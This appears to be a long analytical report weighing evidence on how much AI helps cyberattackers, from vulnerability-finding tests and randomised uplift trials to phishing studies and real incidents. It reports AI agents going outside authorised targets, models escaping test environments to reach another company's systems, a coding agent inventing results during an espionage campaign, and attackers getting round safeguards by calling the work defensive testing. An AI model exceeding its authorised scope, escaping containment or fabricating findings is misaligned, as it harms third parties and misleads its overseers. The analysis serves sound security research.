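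Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, and uses these counts to question the high rate of valid findings. That inference goes too far because most reports were still open, and withdrawals probably arrive first, since a maintainer can dismiss a bad report faster than they can fix a real bug. Still, a maintainer may not consider a technically valid finding to be a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, received five reports from Mythos. According to an account Garrity relays, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

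Anthropic says that several other maintainers were severely short of time and that some asked it to report bugs more slowly. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. Because maintainers were short of time, the low share of patches is not good evidence that the findings were wrong. The $20,000 spent on searching OpenBSD leaves out the cost of having experts check the results, and Anthropic says such checking is now slower than finding the bugs.

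### Could smaller models have found the same bugs?

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) rejected the idea that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check. If smaller or older models can find the same bugs, attackers already had most of this capability, and Mythos Preview adds little to it.

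A smaller model's success supports this objection only if nobody showed the model where to look. Suppose a program has 5,000 functions, one of which contains a vulnerability, and a small model flags 80% of faulty functions and 10% of sound ones. If a tester shows it only the faulty function, it has an 80% chance of succeeding. If it has to search the whole program, it will flag about 500 sound functions, and the faulty one will be hard to pick out even if the model flags it too.

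Earlier models did have such help in most of the tests above. In the 2025 final, they made most of their gains over fuzzing on challenges where they were given a recent code change. FuzzingBrain V2 and Claude Code were told which test program to use.

But older models have also found unknown bugs without being told where they were. Sheng and colleagues ran FuzzingBrain V2 on open-source projects, spending about $200 on each, and found 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 of these when the paper appeared. False alarms were less of a problem because the system automatically tested suspected bugs. On the 40 competition challenges, it flagged about 1,000 distinct suspected bugs, and a second agent rejected more than 900 of them. In another case, the security company AISLE found and fixed a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported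 it, according to VulnCheck, Garrity's employer.

Finding serious bugs therefore does not require Mythos Preview, as the objection says. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many vulnerabilities, but says that they miss the most sophisticated ones. Its best evidence is a test on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points and graded the worst crash that each run caused from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program).

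| Severity of crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150–175 | 595 at levels 1 and 2 together |
| 2 | about 100 | |
| 3 | 1 | a handful at levels 3 and 4 together |
| 4 | 0 | |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

None of the models had been shown a bug, so this comparison is much fairer than one that gives a small model the faulty function. Mythos Preview caused between two and four times as many minor crashes as the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, depending on whether the older models' level 1 figures include their level 2 crashes. Its advantage was much greater for the most severe crashes. Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6 despite its lower price.

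Carlini and colleagues gave each model the same number of runs but do not say what each run cost. If a Mythos Preview run costs five times as much as a Sonnet run, a fair test would give Sonnet five tries at each starting point, which might close much of the gap in minor crashes. The extra tries would be less likely to close the gap at level 5, which neither older model reached in about 7,000 runs.

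Results from the Firefox browser support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them high in severity. Anthropic says that Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many. It does not say how much time or money was spent on the second search, so some of the increase may reflect a bigger effort.

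## Testing what AI adds to human attackers

The bug-finding tests mostly compared one system with another. They show what a model can find, but an attacker also has to know what to ask, recognise wrong answers and use the correct ones. Some attackers would have succeeded without the model. Researchers measure uplift directly by giving AI to some people but not others and comparing what the two groups achieve.

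### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more skilled might choose AI more often, and the results of their skill would then look like an effect of the AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

The rest of the design involves compromises. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on such trials in fields from biosecurity to education. Criminals and spies don't volunteer, so researchers recruit students or professionals, who have different motives and constraints. How much AI helps participants depends on their practice with it as well as their security knowledge. One interviewee expected a complete beginner with AI to gain little from it at first,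 but perhaps a lot after six months of practice.

The control group usually gets a search engine and other ordinary tools, but no AI. The ban on AI is hard to enforce because participants can open a chatbot on their phones. If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the control group succeeds 25% of the time and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15.

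The AI can also change during the trial. One interviewee described a cybersecurity study in which the model began refusing more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. Because participants know whether they have AI, some of the measured effect may also come from their expectations.

Researchers must also decide what to measure. The number of completed attacks is closest to what matters, but if the attack is hard, almost everyone fails and the groups look the same. Steps completed, points scored or time taken give more information, but may include progress that would never have led to a successful attack. Any trial also covers only a few of the ways to attack a system, so finding no uplift on those does not rule out uplift on others.

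The size of the trial limits what it can detect. Its *statistical power* is the chance that it will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size is real. With the customary 5% significance level and 80% power, the smallest difference in success rates that a trial can reliably detect is roughly

smallest difference = 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the typical success rate and *n* is the number of people in each group. Halving the smallest difference takes four times as many people. These are the results when about half of the participants succeed:

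| Participants in total | Smallest difference the trial can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 40 | 44 points |
| 110 | 27 points |
| 157 | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 9 points |
| 5,000 | 4 points |

The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial of the median size could easily miss an uplift of 15 points, which would matter a great deal if real attackers gained it.

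In an early trial of this kind, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 405B with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts and half novices, on hacking challenges, with a search engine as the baseline. They found no significant uplift and only marginal benefits for novices. But they acknowledged that success rates varied so much from person to person that they could detect only large effects. The trial was weak evidence against a moderate uplift even in 2024, and it has little bearing on current models.

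### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a larger trial, focused on attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants tested between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

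Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of challenges that made up a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Aguirre and colleagues sorted the participants into skill tiers and looked for uplift in each.

The uplift in completing a whole chain was mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

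AI may have helped on the easiest chain even though the result was not significant, because a non-significant result means only that chance could plausibly explain the gap. Suppose half of the participants were novices, and 20% of novices without AI completed the chain, compared with 38% of those with it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to +38 percentage points, a range that includes both no effect and a near-tripling of the success rate, from 20% to 58%. If the true uplift were 18 points, a trial of this size would have less than a 50% chance of finding it significant. Detecting it reliably would take about 190 novices, and detecting a 5-point uplift among technical participants could take more than 3,000 people.

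The apparent difference in uplift between novices and technical participants is even less certain. On the same assumptions, the 13-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited, although it fits other studies in which AI narrowed differences in skill.

The failures on the harder chains, however, are informative. If 78 people had AI and none of them completed a chain, the true completion rate for people like them would probably be below 4%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these models, used in this way, did not enable people below expert level to complete the harder chains.

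Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI helped them get started more than it helped with later steps, by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because participants were randomly assigned to use AI, but the comparison includes only those who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly when they would otherwise not have finished, the comparison would understate how much AI sped people up.

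Refusals probably reduced the uplift too. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, or a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. If refusals had completely cancelled the benefit for that fifth, an average uplift of 18 points would mean 22.5 points for the rest. The actual effect is unknown, and comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not reveal it, because those who made more ambitious requests probably met more refusals.

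Whether to correct for refusals depends on what the trial is meant to measure. A trial of what a public chatbot offers a novice attacker should leave them in, because the attacker would meet them too. To measure what the same model could do without safeguards, researchers need to test a version that does not refuse. The distinction matters for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove their safeguards.

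### The same challenges with agents

RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026, and four weeks later published a re-test that made the trial's results look very dated. The re-test, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code.

| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chatbots from 2025 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
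| Who did the work | People, half of them with AI | The agent, with minimal human help |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost everyone failed | The agent solved them all |

Model use for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. In one case, a model built on progress another model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning about systems that defenders have only partly cleaned up after an attack. It also means at least one run was easier than a fresh start would have been.

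The re-test had no novices and no control group, so it did not strictly measure uplift, but the original trial provides a baseline. If almost nobody could complete the harder chains without AI, and anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete them, the uplift on those chains is close to 100 percentage points. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without security expertise can now carry out such attacks. This is a reasonable inference because the agent needed little instruction, but testing novices would give better evidence. Some novices would fail to install the agent, and others might not notice that it had stalled.

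An uplift trial can be out of date by the time it is published, because recruiting people, testing them and analysing the results takes months. The human baseline stays valid for longer, since people working without AI probably did not become much better at these challenges between January and April. RAND could therefore reuse its control group and repeat only the part of the test that involved AI, which was cheaper. This is a good model for future trials, as long as the researchers keep their challenges private and working.

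The re-test used newer models and also let them act as agents. With a chatbot, the user has to run each suggested command, copy back the result and decide what to ask next. An agent does these steps itself. To separate the effects of the two changes, RAND could run the 2025 models as agents and have people use the 2026 models as chatbots.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants who had an AI assistant with several models in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. It found that poor prompts and missing context often limited the participants more than the models' reasoning did. Novices in particular tended to repeat a request in the hope of a better answer.

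On the same challenges, the best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points at a cost of $96.32. That score would have put it second among the human teams. But it was the best of 12 combinations of agent program and model, and weaker combinations did much worse, so it overstates what someone would get by picking one at random. The study also had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much the assistant helped.

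### People working with an agent

A more recent trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested people working with an AI agent. It matched 40 participants in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could not use any language model. Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it seldom refused to help with authorised testing. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network and could directly reach only its outer part.

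They checked every reported finding and gave it between 1 and 8 points for severity.

| | Without AI | With the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | no |
| Went outside the authorised targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials. The share of people who reached the internal network rose by 50 percentage points, which is also very unlikely to be due to chance.

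This trial had a quarter as many participants as RAND's but produced a much clearer result, mainly because the effect was far larger. Matching also removed some of the variation between people, and a graded score recorded partial progress that a pass-or-fail test would have missed. The two trials don't contradict each other, because RAND's participants were less skilled and used chatbots.

The uplift was uneven. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone without AI, while the best score with the agent was 135. The group without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with the agent made, including one critical flaw and ten of high severity. People who use the same agent may tend to follow the same paths, and Yu and colleagues saw signs of this in the logs.

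The researchers conclude that a person and an agent together can get further than either can alone, because the agent alone scored well but never reached the internal network. The comparison with people working alone supports this. The comparison with the agent alone is weak, because they ran it only once, though 20 runs would have been cheap. Seven of the 20 people with the agent also failed to reach the internal network. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of success, a single run would fail about a third of the time.

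The control group had no AI at all, which may have made the uplift look larger. In a survey by the same researchers, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used language models for this work in the past year, and people who suddenly lose a tool they rely on may do worse than people who never had it. A comparison with no AI also cannot show how much a newer model would add for people who already use one.

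### Competitions and self-selection

Hacking competitions have far more participants than any trial. The largest comparison of this kind comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour online contest that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges.

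At least one challenge was solved by 87 AI teams (72.5%, though the report gives 73.3%) and 441 human teams (46%). Hack The Box also says AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, however, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of only 1.7.

Part of the difference arises because Hack The Box calculated the larger figure by working out the ratio of AI to human solve rates for each challenge and then averaging the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any teams solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, while on a harder challenge the rates are 4% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 8, so their average is 5. But across both challenges, the average solve rate is 22% for AI teams and 10.25% for human teams, a ratio of about 2.1.

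A more serious problem is that the teams chose whether to use AI. Nobody assigned them at random, although Hack The Box calls the comparison "controlled". In an invented example, strong teams solve 60% of challenges and weak teams 10%, with or without AI. If half of the AI teams are strong but only a tenth of the human teams are, the AI teams solve 35% on average and the human teams 15%. The AI teams appear more than twice as good, although the true uplift is zero.

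Strong teams do appear to adopt AI more often. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that only 54 teams registered agents at a 2026 Hack The Box contest, but these included 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. The agents may have helped these teams reach the top, or the best teams may have been the first to adopt them. Hack The Box acknowledges that a team's high rank does not show that its agent caused it.

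Comparing only the best teams does not solve the problem. Among the top 5% of each group, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate fell from 3.2 to 1.69 times. Hack The Box concludes that AI adds less for experts. This may be true, but the top 5% of the 120 AI teams is only six teams, and without AI those six might not have matched the top 48 human teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human teams, so the best of them was more likely to be exceptional.

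Speed is also hard to compare. Hack The Box found that the top AI teams solved challenges about four times as fast as the top human teams, and that AI teams as a whole were 43% faster by median time per challenge. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as slightly slower on average among all teams that solved something. Both comparisons leave out the teams that failed, so they have the same weakness as the completion times in RAND's trial.

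The competition is still useful evidence of what teams with AI could do in late 2025. To estimate uplift from such data, organisers could compare the change in each team's results after it adopted AI with the change over the same period in similar teams that didn't adopt it. Offering agents to a random half of the teams that want them would be better still.

### Agents against professionals

A small sample also limits the Stanford comparison, which tested the agent system ARTEMIS and ten professional penetration testers on a live university network. ARTEMIS placed second overall, behind one of the professionals. Lin and colleagues recruited the professionals through referrals and security communities, paid them $2,000 each, and ran each of the two versions of ARTEMIS once. They acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful significance tests.

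If both versions of ARTEMIS had been as good as a randomly chosen professional from the same pool, the higher-ranked one would still have beaten at least nine of the ten professionals about one time in three. The result therefore shows that ARTEMIS can compete with professionals, but it is weak evidence that ARTEMIS is better than most of them.

ARTEMIS and the professionals each missed flaws that the other found. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required working through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an older server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. ARTEMIS also made more false reports. Two of the better version's 11 findings and five of the other version's 11 were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports.

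Lin and colleagues then gave the cheaper version hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each of them with at least one level of hint. They infer that ARTEMIS had trouble noticing these flaws rather than exploiting them. A human partner could supply such hints, and people may have done so in Yu and colleagues' trial, where they told the agent what to do next in nearly half of their 1,131 interventions.

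### Phishing trials

Phishing is easier to test because researchers can randomise the targets instead of the attackers. One team can write to thousands of people, but a trial with thousands of skilled attackers would be nearly impossible to organise.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on 101 volunteers, randomly divided into four groups. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a university as part of its security training. Both studies counted how many recipients clicked a link.

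| Study | Type of email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary phishing | about 25 | 12% |
| | Written by human experts | about 25 | 54% |
| | Written by AI | about 25 | 54% |
| | Written by AI with human help | about 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| | Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| | Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
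| | Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the journal version of the smaller trial, gives the same click rates. Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed on par with human experts. They had calculated that 100 to 125 participants would be enough, assuming a large effect. The gap between AI and ordinary phishing was that large, and it is too wide to be chance. But with 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and the experts runs from about −28 to +28 percentage points, so the trial could not have distinguished equal performance from a substantial advantage for either.

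The human baseline was also weak. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, based on detailed research, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. An expert who had researched each recipient might have done much better.

Czybik and colleagues included such a baseline. A senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing each email, using the same information the AI had. The researcher's emails got 2.4 times the click rate of the AI's. Although the human group was small, its true click rate was probably at least 17%, so chance does not explain the gap. Czybik and colleagues used AI models small enough to run on their own hardware, and stronger models were available.

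In Czybik and colleagues' study, AI personalisation also clearly raised the click rate, by a factor of about 1.7 compared with generic phishing sent to people who also had public information online. They report that it nearly tripled the rate, but this overstates the effect because most of their generic emails went to people without public information, who could not receive personalised ones. As a check, they also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. The click rates they report for these people average about 5.9%, which is the baseline for the factor of 1.7.

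BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the real danger is greater than the study suggests, because the models were simple and the recipients had received security training and knew that a phishing exercise was coming. But the university also let the emails bypass its spam filter, which a real attacker could not count on. In the smaller trial, the volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may partly explain why so many clicked. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than the absolute click rates, which are a poor guide to real attacks.

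AI may add more by cutting costs than by writing better emails. Czybik and colleagues estimate that each personalised AI email cost about $0.03 and took 45 seconds to produce, while the human took seven minutes. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the human emails cost $3.50 each, or about $14 per click. The AI emails cost about $0.30 per click, roughly a fiftieth as much.

How much this helps an attacker depends on whether they are short of money or targets. With $1,000 and an unlimited supply of targets, the AI would get more than 3,000 clicks and the human about 70. If only 100 people are worth targeting, the AI would get 10 clicks and the human about 24, so a patient attacker would do better to write the emails by hand.

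## Looking for uplift in real attacks

Trials measure what volunteers achieve with AI on test networks. Learning whether criminals and spies gain as much requires data on real incidents, such as breach reports, official warnings and the records of AI companies. People who use this evidence often confuse three claims:

- Attackers use AI.
- Attacks have increased.
- AI caused the increase.

Attackers may use AI to save themselves work without attacking more often than before. Even if attackers use AI and attacks have increased, AI may not have caused the increase, because attacks also increase when stolen data becomes more valuable or a new gang starts up.

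### What incident records leave out

Victims see the effects of an attack and perhaps some traces of the attacker's tools. An exploit written by a language model can look just like one written by a person. The number of AI attacks on record therefore depends on defenders as well as attackers:

recorded AI attacks = attacks × share that use AI × share of those that someone detects and recognises as AI

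Suppose 200 attacks a month use AI and defenders recognise 10% of them, so they record 20. If a widely read alert then teaches defenders what to look for and they recognise 40%, they will record 80 a month, even though the attackers have changed nothing.

Each AI company can see only what its own users ask its models to do, and nobody sees what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private machine. Breach reports have a different weakness, because their number depends on who has to report, how quickly, and whether two companies report the same event.

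Even perfect records would leave the question of cause:

increase due to AI = attacks observed − attacks expected in the same period without AI

Researchers can't observe what the level of attacks would have been in the same year without AI, so they have to estimate it, for example from the earlier trend or from kinds of attack that AI helps with less.

### The espionage case of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale outside a laboratory. The operators told the model the work was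 defensive security testing. By Anthropic's estimate, the agent then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from studying targets to sorting stolen data, and people intervened at a few decision points.

The case is strong evidence that a capable attacker used AI for most stages of an attack, but much weaker evidence of uplift. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check them. Nobody knows how many of the thirty targets the same group would have breached without AI. The share of the work that the agent did does not measure uplift, because an ordinary scanning program also does nearly all of the work of scanning.

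The main source of evidence about the espionage case is Anthropic, which sells the product involved. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI developers, who need to raise enormous sums, have mixed product releases with announcements that spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", particularly about cyber security. Their argument is a reason to want outside confirmation, but it fits this case poorly, because a company trying to advertise its model's power would have little reason to report that the model made things up and that most of the intrusions failed.

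The group also chose a commercial service whose owner could monitor the group's activity. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the campaign might never have become known as an AI attack.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard database of attackers' techniques. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reproduces the company's summary.

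Of the 832 users, 560 (67.3%) used AI for preparation, such as writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six.

If the accounts were split about evenly between the two periods, the rise is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from a change in which accounts entered the study. Anthropic included only the banned accounts it had enough detail to assess thoroughly. In an invented example, 1,000 malicious users are active in each period, and 300 of them are high-risk. In the first period, the company gathers enough detail on 40% of the high-risk users and 40% of the others, so high-risk users make up 120 of 400 cases, or 30%. In the second period, it has become better at investigating serious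 cases and gathers enough detail on 80% of the high-risk users but only 25% of the others. High-risk users now make up 240 of 415 cases, or 58%, although they are still 30% of all malicious users.

Anthropic also reports that AI use shifted towards activity inside compromised networks. The use of AI to identify valid accounts there rose 8.9%, and AI-assisted phishing fell 8.6%. How much these changes matter depends on whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes, because a relative rise of 8.9% could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

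The least skilled users in the study used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now performs technical tasks for people who could not do them alone. That would be capability uplift, and it agrees with RAND's re-test, in which a coding agent solved challenges that almost all participants in the original trial had failed. But every user in the study had AI, so the study cannot show how large the gap between skilled and unskilled users would have been without it. It also counts the techniques people asked for help with rather than successful attacks.

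### The "marked rise" of autumn 2026

By September 2026, AI was clearly finding many more vulnerabilities, but there was little sign of more attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had released fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual review on November 3, the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

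Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The two statements can both be true, because investigators may need weeks to recognise an attack as AI-assisted, and attacks can rise considerably without rising as fast as the number of newly found flaws. But "marked" is imprecise, and the agency was looking for a rise because it had just warned of an unprecedented one in incidents.

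The NCSC attributed the rise to *agentic offensive frameworks*, which are programs that direct a language model through an attack. Their developers intended them for authorised security testing, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks were faster and cheaper than people working without them, searched more exhaustively, and adapted immediately when something failed. However, the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

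This is mostly what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. It may still be capability uplift for attackers who could not have used the underlying tools themselves, and the NCSC described "an uplift in capability". The attacks could therefore still do a lot of harm even though they are not novel. For example, attackers are now more likely to find an old flaw that an organisation left unfixed for years because nobody was likely to find it.

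The frameworks also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect. This helps defenders but distorts the statistics. If attackers switch from quiet manual methods to noisy agents, the number of detected attacks will rise even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

### One campaign and two American warnings

There are better numbers for a campaign that began on September 25. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over several weeks and breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The agents used about $5,000 of tokens from DeepSeek models and Claude Code.

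The $5,000 works out to $50 per breach, or about $4 per website tried, not counting the hacker's time in setting up the agents. The professional testers in the Stanford comparison cost $60 an hour, so $4 would pay for only four minutes of their time per site, and the saving over human testers is very large. But a criminal without AI would more likely have run a conventional scanner on all 1,200 sites, which costs almost nothing. The uplift is therefore the number of breaches that the scanner would have missed, which nobody has reported.

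The US government has described a broader pattern in less detail. On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement worldwide since at least October. It did not name the US agencies targeted or the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The same week, CISA, the US cyber defence agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI had already warned in November about ARTEX, a framework that it says various attackers have used since at least August.

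These warnings are good evidence that attackers use AI, since both agencies can examine victims' systems. But they contain no totals, so they are little help in estimating how much attacks have increased. It is also hard to be sure which attacks used the tool. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool's name can appear in the traffic it sends, but that attackers can replace it with a harmless-looking label. A search for the name would miss attackers who had done this.

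### A step change on a test range

On December 1, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It is based on a test, so it does not confirm the autumn rise. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute had built a cyber range without deliberately adding a way to break in. Two of OpenAI's newest models solved it in every run that finished, with their safeguards switched off and no defenders responding.

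The result is evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do, but it probably does not explain the autumn attacks. Those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, while the range required models to find and carry out a complex attack path. An older OpenAI model failed every attempt at the range.

Some real intrusions show what models can do even though no hostile attacker was involved. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In July, several OpenAI models left what the company believed was an isolated test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment, since the models were doing what the testers had asked. Counting such cases as "AI attacks" will overstate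 how much criminals have gained.

### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

The most striking statistics come from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, which published monthly counts of breach reports in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The counts cover only unauthorised access, not lost laptops or misdirected emails.

| Month, 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | More than 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
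|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate of reports in October was five times September's. At September's rate, the commission would have received about 160 reports in those 16 days. If reports had grown as fast from September to October as they did from August to September, it would have received about 200. Either way, more than 600 reports remain unexplained.

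One attack can produce many reports, however. When a company stores its customers' data with a contractor, both may report the same breach, so an attack on a contractor with 200 clients could produce 201 reports. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, notes that attacks which spread in this way are becoming more common as companies rely on cloud services. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the table also reflects when they discovered breaches, which may be long after the attacks. The figures are also provisional.

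Publicity may have added to the total, since it probably led some companies to check their systems and find older breaches. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that a minister appealed to the public on October 6, the government brought the relevant ministries together on October 8, and it sent businesses an alert on October 9.

Kuramochi, the chief technology officer of the Japanese security firm LAC, made the sceptical case on October 6, before the commission had published its figures. *不正アクセスなぜ急増 原因はAIか、それとも…… 専門家の見解は* (吉川, 2026) quotes Kuramochi as saying that the cluster of announcements in late September came largely from investigations and disclosures that happened to finish together. Kuramochi also saw no public evidence that the attackers had used AI agents or belonged to a single campaign.

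The sizes of the breaches make it likely that at least some of the increase is real. Publicity should mainly add small breaches, which companies might otherwise have missed or not reported, because a breach affecting more than a million people is hard to overlook. But the daily rate of these very large breaches rose about eightfold from September to October, compared with about fivefold for those affecting up to 100,000 people. The size of the real increase is still uncertain, because double reporting could account for some of the 22 very large breaches and investigators may have found several at once.

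Evidence that AI was responsible is less direct. On October 26, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office judged it highly likely that the attackers had used AI to study targets and break in. It said the attackers searched websites exhaustively for a way in, then looked for databases of personal information and stole the data within a fairly short time. This matches what the NCSC says about agentic frameworks. But conventional software can also scan exhaustively and steal data quickly, so this pattern alone does not show that the attackers used a language model.

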